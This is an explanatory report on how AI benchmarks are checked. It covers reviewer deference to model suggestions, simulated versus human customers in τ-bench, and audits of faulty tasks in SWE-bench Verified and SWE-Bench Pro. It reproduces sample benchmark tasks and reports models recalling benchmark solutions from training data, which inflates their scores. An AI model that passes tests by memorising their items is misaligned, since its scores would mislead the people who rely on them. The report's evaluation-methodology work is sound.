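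A full audit can still miss faults, and in *WorldBench* only a quarter of the candidates had a second reviewer. If each reviewer overlooks a fifth of the faults and their mistakes are independent, two reviewers will both overlook only 4%. That share could be higher if both start from the same machine-written answer, because they may well make the same mistakes.

### Reviewers who see the machine's answer first

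In all four audits, people checked an answer they had already been given. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how seeing an answer first affects people's judgement. In the main experiment, crowdworkers read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and marked which of 20 themes each one contained. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some groups worked unaided, and others saw suggestions from a model. In total, 410 people took part.

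Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. When they could see the suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. The workers felt more confident with the suggestions but weren't faster.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels to grade the models by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses themes or adds wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, the scores were 0.44 and 0.79. The scores rose because workers who saw a model's suggestions chose labels closer to that model's, not because either model had improved.

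Agreement between workers also rose. All five chose the same theme for 8% of GPT-4's suggestions when they worked unaided, but for 38% when the screen highlighted the suggestions in advance. High agreement between reviewers is therefore weak evidence that a label is correct if they all saw the same suggestion.

Choosing themes is subjective, and some suggestions may have helped the workers notice things they had overlooked. The workers also weren't experts. Someone who handles refunds every day would probably be harder to sway about whether a refund is due.

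But people also accept wrong suggestions when there is a clear right answer. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they found accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured automation, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much better people would have done without them.

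One problem with the usual review form is that approving an answer takes one click, while rejecting it means writing a new one. A team could ask reviewers only to flag faults and have someone else repair them. It could also make approval take some work. *WorldBench* asked its reviewers which information in each file was necessary for the task, which they couldn't answer without reading the files.

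A more direct remedy is to have people judge before they see the machine's answer, as in the labelling project described in *WhoSaidIt* (2026). The model's labels, revealed afterwards, could still help because they sometimes caught things people had missed, such as the link between the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" and the label "vegetarian".

Other projects keep the machine's answer visible but make it less authoritative. In *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), people see two conflicting outputs and choose between them. In *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), a person settles disagreements between a human label and a model's label, shown in random order, without knowing which is which. Both methods rely on disagreement to flag possible mistakes, so a mistake that both sides share can go unnoticed.

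A team might check its own reviews for deference by comparing them with labels chosen independently. In *ATBench*, reviewers who saw the existing failure-mode label changed it in 13.5% of unsafe trajectories, while students who chose a label independently differed from the corrected one 32.7% of the time. Deference may explain part of this gap, but the reviewers were also supposed to change a label only if the trajectory didn't support it, so they would have kept a defensible label even if it wasn't their first choice. The students labelled only unsafe trajectories, so there is no similar comparison for the safe-or-unsafe verdicts.

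The refund team could have a member of the support staff write down the right outcome for each of the 41 cases without seeing the model's reference answers, and then compare the two sets. With thousands of cases, it could do this for a random hundred. If the answers written blind differ from the model's much more often than ordinary reviewers correct the model's answers, someone should examine the differences to see whether the reviewers are missing errors or the tasks have more than one good answer.

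## Simulated customers compared with real people in τ-bench

Reviewers can read a task, its records and its reference answer before an agent attempts it, but not the customer's side of the conversation, which a model writes during the run. To find out how much this matters, two groups of researchers had people take the simulated customer's place in *τ-bench*, the test that the rules in the lamp example come from.

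*τ-bench* has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. The retail agent cancels or changes pending orders and handles returns and exchanges of delivered ones. The airline agent books, changes and cancels flights. Both receive a written policy at the start. The airline policy is harder to guess; for example, the free baggage allowance depends on the cabin and the customer's membership tier. When Yao and colleagues withheld the policy, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33% to 11% on airline tasks, but only from 61% to 57% on retail tasks.

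In one retail task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and swap a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. Davis will take whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. To succeed, the agent must process the return, make no other change to the database, and include both numbers in its messages.

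GPT-4 plays Davis, a customer, from short instructions that end by describing Davis as in debt, sad and "very brief". Yao and colleagues used settings that made the agent's replies as predictable as possible but let the customer's replies vary. When an agent passes a task once and fails it the next time, the difference may therefore come from the customer's wording. GPT-4o passed 61% of its retail attempts, but its chance of passing the same task eight times in a row was below 25%.

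The successor test, *τ²-bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), divides each brief into the reason for the call, what the customer knows, what the customer doesn't know, and how to behave. In one task, Ivan Hernandez knows his user ID and home city but not whether his order has shipped, and he can't remember his email address. The simulator also has general instructions to reveal information only when the agent asks for it.

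Even with these briefs, annotators found at least one mistake by the simulated customer in 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline conversations. A mistake was serious enough to stop the agent from completing the task in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline conversations. The rates were lower in a new set of telephone-support tasks, at 16% for all mistakes and 6% for serious ones. In these tasks, the simulated customer operates a mock phone and can check whether airplane mode is on instead of making up an answer.

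### Eighteen tasks in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) first tested how changing only the simulated customer affects the agent's success rate. GPT-4o, the agent on all the retail tasks, succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two other customer models produced rates in between. A developer who switches to a newer customer model could mistake this difference of about 9 points for an improvement in the agent. The true difference is uncertain because each figure averages only three runs, and the runs varied by more than 3 points for both Claude models.

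The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 retail tasks. To cover a range of difficulty, they first had GPT-4o play both the agent and the customer five times in each task, and chose three tasks at each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. Each participant attempted four tasks with GPT-4o as the agent.

With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. With simulated customers, it succeeded on the same tasks 50% of the time, averaged across the six levels. The difference is only about 5 points because larger gaps in opposite directions at different levels partly cancel out.

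Seshadri and colleagues measure these with a calibration error. At each level, they take the difference between success with people and success with the simulator, ignoring its sign. They then average the differences, giving each level a weight equal to its share of the human conversations:

calibration error = sum over levels of (share of conversations × |success with people − success with simulator|).

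An error of 0 means the simulator and people give the same success rate at every level. For US participants, the error was 15.1 points. The paper gives exact results for two levels. The last row below follows from the published averages if every level had the same number of conversations.

| Level | Success with simulator | Success with US participants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 30.8% | 30.8 points |
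| 60% | 60% | 39.0% | 21.0 points |
| Average of the other four | 60% | about 50% | about 9.7 points |

The calibration error is then (30.8 + 21.0 + 4 × 9.7) / 6 = 15.1. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated customers underestimate an agent's success on the hardest tasks and overestimate it on moderately difficult ones.

### Are the hardest tasks easier with people?

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers sorted them. They used the same five runs to assign each task to a difficulty level and to set its simulated success rate. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time in the long run has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of failing it five times in a row, and the task then counts as a 0% task. Some tasks are therefore in this group partly because of bad luck. Because of regression to the mean, the agent will probably do better on the group in later conversations,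 whether a person or the same simulator plays the customer.

The size of the effect depends on how the tasks' long-run success rates are distributed. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally common, a task with k successes in five runs has an expected long-run rate of (k + 1) / 7, which is 14% for tasks at the 0% level and 57% for those at the 60% level.

With these rates, the gap on the hardest tasks shrinks from 30.8 to 16.5 points, so luck could explain almost half of it. The gap at the 60% level shrinks only from 21.0 to 18.1 points. The overall calibration error could fall from 15.1 to about 10. If many tasks are almost impossible for the agent, the correction should be smaller. The hardest level also contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could account for much of the remaining gap there.

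A second experiment shows how unstable the levels are. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite and repeated the five runs, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level. They take this as a sign that difficulty depends on the prompt, but if success rates are spread evenly, about 11 tasks would be expected to move even with an unchanged prompt. Sorting the tasks with one set of runs and measuring the simulated rate with another would avoid the problem.

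The claim that simulators overstate success on moderately difficult tasks holds up better, as does the finding that results differ between groups of people.

### A gap between dialects

The US participants described themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% against 33.4%), but only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English.

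The agent also took the right action with the wrong details more often for these speakers, in 39% of conversations compared with 25%. The study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race, because the researchers selected participants by both together. Among people aged 18 to 34, the differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

One simulated customer represented all these people, so the simulated rate was 50% for everyone. That rate nearly matches the average for speakers of Standard American English but is about 11 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A team that tests only with this simulator would not see that the agent serves some customers worse than others.

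Seshadri and colleagues also tried giving the simulated customer a local name and city. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India but rose by 8.6 for Kenya. They re-sorted the tasks each time, so some of these changes may also be due to chance.

### All 165 tasks with 451 people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, covers all 165 tasks in *τ-bench*. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer, through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three separate groups each worked through all the tasks, producing 495 conversations. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The researchers also had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks.

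The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers, up to 77.8% of the time. That 14-point gap comes from the most extreme of the 31 simulators, so a typical simulator inflates success by less.

The simulated customers also wrote differently from people. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the simulators that Zhou and colleagues examined most closely.

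| Share of the customer's turns | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contains a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expresses uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Suggests a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and a postcode. The person playing the customer types "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gives these details in full sentences and adds that it doesn't remember the order number. The person takes eight turns to finish, compared with three for GPT-4o.

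Zhou and colleagues argue that simulators create an "easy mode" by giving information early and staying cooperative when the agent makes a mistake. This is plausible, but their main experiment doesn't test it directly because it doesn't vary these behaviors one at a time. The simulators may also raise success rates by following the brief more carefully than people do.

### The User-Sim Index

To compare the simulators, Zhou and colleagues combine six measures into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

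index = (style + information + clarification + reaction + ratings + 100 × (1 − calibration error)) / 6.

The first four terms compare simulated and real customers on how they write, how much information they give at once, how they deal with uncertainty, and how they react when things go wrong. The ratings term compares how the simulator and people answer a survey about the agent. The calibration error is similar to the one Seshadri and colleagues used, but on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhou and colleagues sort tasks by their average success across all the simulators, so a few unlucky runs have much less influence on a task's level.

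Each behavioural measure compares two numbers by doubling the smaller, dividing by their sum and multiplying by 100. For short turns, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 1.0 / (1.0 + 29.0) = 6.7. For polite turns, it scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0) = 47.6. The style term is the average of several such scores.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction | Ratings | Calibration error | Index |
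|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 73.7 | 0.096 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 67.4 | 0.140 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |

The scores for people come from comparing the three groups of participants with each other, so their index of 92.7 is a realistic upper limit for a simulator. DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest, with 76.0. Stronger models were not generally better at playing customers. Claude Opus 4, for example, scored 59.2, below the much smaller GPT-4o-mini at 72.1.

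People have a calibration error of 0.081 rather than zero because each group had only one conversation per task, so chance affects the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matches that figure despite having one of the lowest indexes. The agent succeeds about as often with it as with people at each level of difficulty, even though it doesn't write like a customer. A team that wants to estimate its agent's success rate might do better with this simulator than with DeepSeek-V3.1. Four of the index's six parts measure behaviour and only one measures success, so it makes sense for a team to look at the part that covers what it wants to measure.

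The behavioural scores are also approximate. They depend largely on word lists and text patterns, and the reaction score counts signs of frustration anywhere in the conversation, even if the agent hasn't made a mistake.

### When customers disagree with the grader

After each conversation, the participants in Zhou and colleagues' study said whether the agent had completed the task. About 180 of the 495 conversations officially failed, but participants considered 70.6% of these (roughly 127) successful. They also considered 33% of the officially successful conversations unsuccessful or only partly successful.

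Some of the disagreement may come from correct refusals, in which the agent does its job but the customer gets no refund. Of the conversations in which participants reported that the agent had refused because of the company's policy and had explained why, 81% passed the official check.

The participants' verdicts can't replace the official ones, because customers can't see the database. A refund to the wrong card looks like a success to them until they see their bank statement. Some of *τ-bench*'s official verdicts are also faulty, but the database check is still better evidence of what the agent changed. Customers can judge whether the conversation was tiring or the explanation made sense, and their ratings of efficiency and overall quality were almost unrelated to the official result.

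Asking a model to fill in the survey doesn't solve this. GPT-5.1 rated the agent 1.11 points more human-like than the participants did on a three-option scale. It also overestimated how willing people would be to use the agent again.

### People were playing a part too

Participants in both studies played customers described in a brief. The person who returned Daiki Johnson's air purifier had never owned one and had no money at stake. Seshadri and colleagues' participants also had to open with a sentence from the brief and avoid making up information. Zhou and colleagues' participants could see some of the agent's reasoning and tool use, which a company would normally hide.

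This could make success with people look too low. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers, matched for difficulty. They blamed the customer alone for 62% of the failures with people and 40% of those with simulated customers. Real customers also leave out details and misunderstand questions, but they aren't working from a brief that they could misread. However, they may be angrier or less patient than a paid study participant.

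Zhou and colleagues also used a model, GPT-5, to remove conversations in which the participant hadn't played the part or answered the survey properly. To check this filter, a researcher labelled 51 conversations by hand. GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that the researcher had accepted, and accepted 2 of the 11 that the researcher had rejected. If GPT-5 tended to reject terse or careless people, the remaining participants would be somewhat easier for the agent to handle than the full group.

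The two studies are therefore good evidence of how people and models differ when they act out the same brief, but weaker evidence of how often the agents would succeed with real customers.

### Making the simulator more human

Telling the simulator how people behave did not improve its overall results in a test by Zhou and colleagues. They used a new prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after mistakes. On 50 tasks, its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. The share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to people's 11%, but the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and emotional language became rarer. The test covers one model and one prompt, so a better prompt might still help.

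In *RealUserSim*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) wanted to replace such general descriptions with the habits of real people. They built 7,275 profiles from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and chatbots. Each profile contains up to 15 commands, such as using "hmm" to show hesitation, usually with examples from the person's messages.

To test the profiles, the researchers had a simulator repeat 600 real conversations. GPT-4o then judged whether the simulated user matched the real one in five respects. With profiles, the match rate rose from 24.2% to 45.3%. Most of the 24.2% came from the user's level of expertise, which simulators matched 93% of the time without a profile. In each of the other four respects, the rate rose from 6–8% to 26–39%.

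In *τ-bench*, Zhu and colleagues found that adding a profile lowered the agent's success by an average of 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. The effect ranged from a fall of 15.5 points to a rise of 7.3 across the six models that played the customer. The largest fall came with gpt-oss-20b on retail tasks, but the researchers say this model ignored the profiles. Without it, the average fall on retail tasks is 1.1 points.

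A lower success rate doesn't show that the simulator has become more realistic, and some of the new failures weren't the agent's fault. In one airline task, the customer is supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. The simulated customer with a hesitant profile agreed to cancel at the first attempt, contrary to its instructions, and the agent received a failing score.

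The experiment also revealed a problem with the original briefs. Some describe the customer's mood, as Mei Davis's does, and models portray these moods very differently, so the same brief can be harder or easier depending on which model plays the customer. When the brief called for a distraught customer, Llama 3 70B added stage directions for sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote that it was upset. Removing the descriptions of mood and manner raised average success on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%.

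Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, compared several of these methods with 483 of Zhou and colleagues' conversations, in which people played the customer and the agent succeeded 61% of the time. They also tested their own method, CUE, which learns from recorded conversations and generates new lists of commands for the simulator. The table shows by how many percentage points the agent's success rate with each simulator differed from its rate with people.

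| Model playing the customer | No profile | WildChat profile | CUE profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 35 | 32 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 9 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 31 | 12 |

The WildChat profiles helped only with GPT 5.4 Mini, and CUE helped only with Gemini. For a realistic success rate, the choice of model matters at least as much as the profile. More convincing customers did not necessarily give more accurate results. With GPT 5.4 Mini, a method called PPol produced the customers that a model judge found hardest to tell from people, but its success rate was 22 points off, compared with 9 for the plain simulator.

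Developers can also train a model to act as a user. One such model, the small UserLM-8B, sometimes began a conversation by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues tested four models trained this way, and the agent succeeded less often with each than with people. They attributed this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions, not to greater realism. In Kantharuban and Mueller's test, the agent's success rate with UserLM-8B differed from its rate with people by 39 points. Larger trained models might do better, since most of those tested were very small.

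Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) judge simulated users by how useful they are for training assistants. They trained assistants with different simulated users, including one trained on real people's messages, and then tested the assistants with 283 people. This is a sensible way to choose a simulated user for training, but one used for testing must also produce accurate scores.

### Repeating a smaller set with people

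Developers often care more about which of two versions of an agent is better than about either one's exact success rate. Neither human study tested whether simulated customers and real people would rank agents the same way, because each used only one agent with people. Inflated scores would make the comparison misleading only if the simulator helped some agents more than others, for example by providing an order number that a weaker agent would have failed to ask for.

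Changing the agent may also change the simulated customers. *The Illusion of Intervention* warns that changing the condition under test can shift the simulated users' characteristics, so that the comparison no longer involves the same population. It recommends checking characteristics that should stay the same. In the online shop, for instance, making the agent politer shouldn't make the simulated customers older or richer.

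Simulators also need to respond to a bad agent as people would. Google Research's *ConvApparel* tests this using people's conversations with a good agent and a bad one. The researchers train a simulator only on the conversations with the good agent, then check whether it shows as much frustration with the bad one as people did.

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. The set should cover every domain and include both easy and hard tasks. Developers should report whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions stay the same. If they use human conversations to improve the simulator, they should test it on different conversations.

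The refund team could follow this advice by having people play the customer in 40 cases with each of two versions of its agent. If the versions' long-run success rates with people are 70% and 60%, and each conversation's outcome is independent of the others, the worse version will score higher about one time in seven. With a set of this size, the team could detect that the simulator inflates success by 20 points or more, but it would need several hundred human conversations to be confident which version is better.

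## Engineers and software agents checking the SWE-bench coding tasks

SWE-bench is a widely used test for coding agents. The agent receives a description of a problem and a body of code, and a program checks the code it returns, so the test needs no simulated customer. The tasks aren't synthetic either, because a program, not a model, assembles them from bug reports, fixes and tests that people wrote while maintaining real software. Several teams have checked the same tasks, some with engineers and some with models, and their results show what reviewers catch and what they miss.

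### How a bug fix becomes a task

SWE-bench, released in 2023, collects reported problems and their fixes from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report a problem by opening an "issue". A developer who fixes it submits the changed code, usually with new tests that check the change. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.

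A patch must pass two sets of tests, both hidden from the agent. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass after the original fix, so they should show whether the patch solves the problem. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the original fix, and show whether the patch has broken anything else.

The original fix serves as the reference answer, and running the tests proves that it passes. The developers wrote the first set of tests to check their own fix, so those tests may reject other fixes that work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The issue reports that a function ignores its "copy" setting. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is out of date, in the exact words the developers had settled on while discussing the fix, so an agent that only makes the setting work will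 fail.

### Three developers for each task

To remove such tasks, OpenAI and the creators of SWE-bench had 93 Python developers review 1,699 tasks chosen at random. Each developer first had to pass a trial on tasks that OpenAI's engineers had already labelled. Three developers then rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear the issue was and, separately, on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. If any of the three gave a 2 or a 3, or reported another major fault, OpenAI dropped the task. It accepted that this rule would also remove some good tasks.

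At least one developer objected to the tests in 61.1% of tasks and to the description in 38.3%. OpenAI dropped 68.3% of the tasks in all, leaving about 539. It selected 500 of these for a set called SWE-bench Verified, keeping as many of the time-consuming tasks as it could and drawing the rest at random.

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. Success also rose among tasks that the developers had rated as equally time-consuming, which suggests that impossible tasks had lowered the original scores. Part of the overall rise could still have come from dropping hard tasks along with faulty ones.

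### The tasks that o3 kept failing

By February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only 6 points in six months. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

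The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check something the description never asked for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, has the first kind of fault. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of code. According to the issue, pyreverse ignores type hints, which programmers add to state what kind of value a variable holds. If a type hint marks the variable "a" as a string, the diagram should show that.

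The developer who fixed this wrote a new helper function called "get_annotation". The issue doesn't mention the name because the function didn't exist yet, but the hidden test file starts by importing it. An agent might solve the problem with its own function, "read_type_hint", and produce correct diagrams. Its patch would still fail, because when the grader opens the test file, Python can't find "get_annotation" and stops with an error before any test in that file can check the diagrams.

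A task from the mathematics library SymPy has the second kind of fault. The original fix dealt with three separate issues about one function, and its tests cover all three, but the task's description contains only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

### From 138 tasks to 500

OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of the tasks it reviewed, but it reviewed only tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are bound to be common. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the whole set, and the true share may be higher because OpenAI didn't review the other 362 tasks.

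Some of those probably have faults as well. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two models read the description and tests of all 500 tasks. Both models flagged the tests as too strict for 117 tasks (23%). These included 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best agents had solved, but also 5% of the tasks that at least nine in ten of those agents had solved. Tests that are too weak are even harder to find by looking at failures, because a false pass looks like any other success.

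The 2024 screening may still have worked fairly well. It removed about 1,160 tasks. If the 16.4% fault rate applies to all 539 tasks that remained, about 88 of them were faulty. The developers would then have caught 93% of the faulty tasks if every removal was justified, or 87% if only half were. Most of the pool was probably faulty to begin with, so many faulty tasks would remain even if the screening caught nine in ten.

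Eight months before OpenAI's audit, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. Brand and Denain read 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. OpenAI found a much higher rate among hard tasks, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance. More reviewers per task will find more faults, though they may also count more borderline ones.

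As a model's score rises, the same number of faulty tasks could explain a larger share of its failures. The last column below shows the maximum share, which assumes that the model fails all 82 faulty tasks.

| Score | Failed tasks out of 500 | Largest share due to the 82 faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 33.2% (GPT-4o in 2024) | 334 | 25% |
| 74.9% (best score in mid-2025) | about 126 | 65% |
| 80.9% (best score in early 2026) | about 96 | 86% |

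In 2024, a developer could ignore the faults in the tasks and take a higher score to mean a better agent. Two years later, most of the possible improvement in scores may have been on tasks that a competent agent had no fair way to solve.

### Passing an impossible task

Even so, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. An agent can pass a hidden test that requires an unstated name by guessing the name, finding a clue in the surrounding code, or reproducing the original fix from its training data. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months.

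In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new setting called "edit_only", which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned a setting of that name and correctly placed it in about version 4.1 of Django. It could have learned this from Django's public release notes without ever seeing the benchmark. Where it learned this makes no difference to the score, because either way the model knew something about the answer that wasn't in the task.

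OpenAI looked for memorised answers more systematically. For every task, it gave GPT-5 the description, the original fix and the tests, and had it question three models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for up to 15 turns. A model judge rated how much each of the three recalled. Since GPT-5 had the answers and might have revealed them, another judge checked the strongest cases of recall for hints.

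All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced a short fix when given part of the issue, though a good programmer might have guessed most of it from the same hint. The evidence of recall is stronger for Gemini 3 Flash, which reproduced details of a task's description and fix, including the exact line numbers, when given only the task's ID.

The examples prove that the models were trained on some of the tasks or their solutions. They don't show how much this raised the scores, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorized. OpenAI stopped publishing results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

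### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro with longer tasks in several programming languages. People wrote fuller instructions for each task, including requirements and the names of any new functions, which should prevent faults like the one in the Pylint task. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months.

OpenAI then audited this test too, and withdrew its recommendation on 8 July 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* confirms the date. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter first checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two reviews of these tasks followed.

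In the first check, software agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which often settles a detail that the instructions leave open. A researcher then read their summaries and made the final decision. In the second check, five engineers reviewed each task. They had to form their own view from the instructions, tests and original fix before consulting the filter's analysis.

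| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of the 286 flagged tasks | 70% | 87% |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share of all 731 with tests that check too little | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers' judgements about the type of fault in a task, such as an overly strict test or a misleading instruction, overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. This figure does not measure agreement on whether the task was broken. The engineers more often found several faults in one task. They also noticed more tests that check too little, perhaps because an agent that studies failed attempts has less reason to look for them.

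Some of the faults were tiny. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions exactly would fail.

### The 445 tasks without a flag

OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken is between the results of the two reviews. Both reviews covered only the 286 flagged tasks, not the other 445. If the filter had missed faults in 10% of those 445, about 45 more tasks would be broken, and the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%.

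OpenAI doesn't say whether the engineers knew that the filter had flagged every task they read. They could easily have guessed, since each task came with an analysis of its possible faults. Forming their own view first should have made them less likely to defer to the machine the way reviewers in other studies did. But someone who expects a fault may judge a borderline task more harshly. "Not broken" wasn't the most common label for any of the 286 tasks, which could mean that the filter was very accurate or that the engineers had come to expect faults.

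OpenAI could have tested both possibilities by mixing in 100 unflagged tasks without telling the engineers which they were. If the engineers had found nothing wrong with those 100, the filter would probably have missed faults in no more than about 3% of the other unflagged tasks, or 13. If they had called many broken, either the filter was missing faults or the engineers were too strict, and a closer look at those tasks could have shown which.

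VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve took a random sample of 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, ran ten model configurations on each task three times, and had a model judge the patches. According to that model, the official tests rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. These rates come from only 30 tasks and depend on the model's judgments being correct, and Datacurve makes a competing benchmark.

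### The benchmark's makers repair it

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), published in October, is the nearest thing to a reply from the benchmark's makers. Dan, Da and their colleagues work at the companies Scale AI and Reflection AI, and Da also helped to create the original benchmark. They cite OpenAI's estimate without disputing it, but they repair the existing benchmark rather than have experienced developers write new ones, as OpenAI proposes.

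After some earlier repairs, they ran two automatic audits. In the first, a model compared each task's instructions with its tests and original fix. In the second, four agent set-ups attempted every task, and a model judged whether each failure was due to the agent or the task. The second audit found 39 tasks that looked faulty and that the first had missed. In one of these, agents had to give the names of the applications installed on a Mac. Two agents followed the instructions and reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample".

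Together, the audits flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours checking the flags and left 45 tasks unchanged because the reported fault wasn't real. In 26 of these, the model had wrongly flagged the instructions as giving away the solution.

The engineers corrected instructions but did not rewrite hidden tests to match, since a looser test might accept wrong solutions. They discarded tasks with faulty tests. Another engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its fix, then solved each corrected task using only the new instructions. Solving a task is a stronger check than reading it, because a missing requirement causes a test to fail. After the engineers added an instruction to remove ".app" to the Mac task, all five systems the researchers compared solved it.

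The new version has 642 tasks. The table counts every task that changed or disappeared, under its main fault.

| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Grading software or set-up decides the result | 228 | 19 |
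| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The total of 480 is 66% of the original test. It includes 228 repairs to grading software, most of which changed which tests run or how the software reads their results. Many of those tasks may have graded most patches correctly before the repairs, so the total doesn't show that OpenAI missed half of the broken tasks. The first four rows contain 212 tasks, or 29% of the original test, which is close to OpenAI's estimate, though the two lists may not contain the same tasks.

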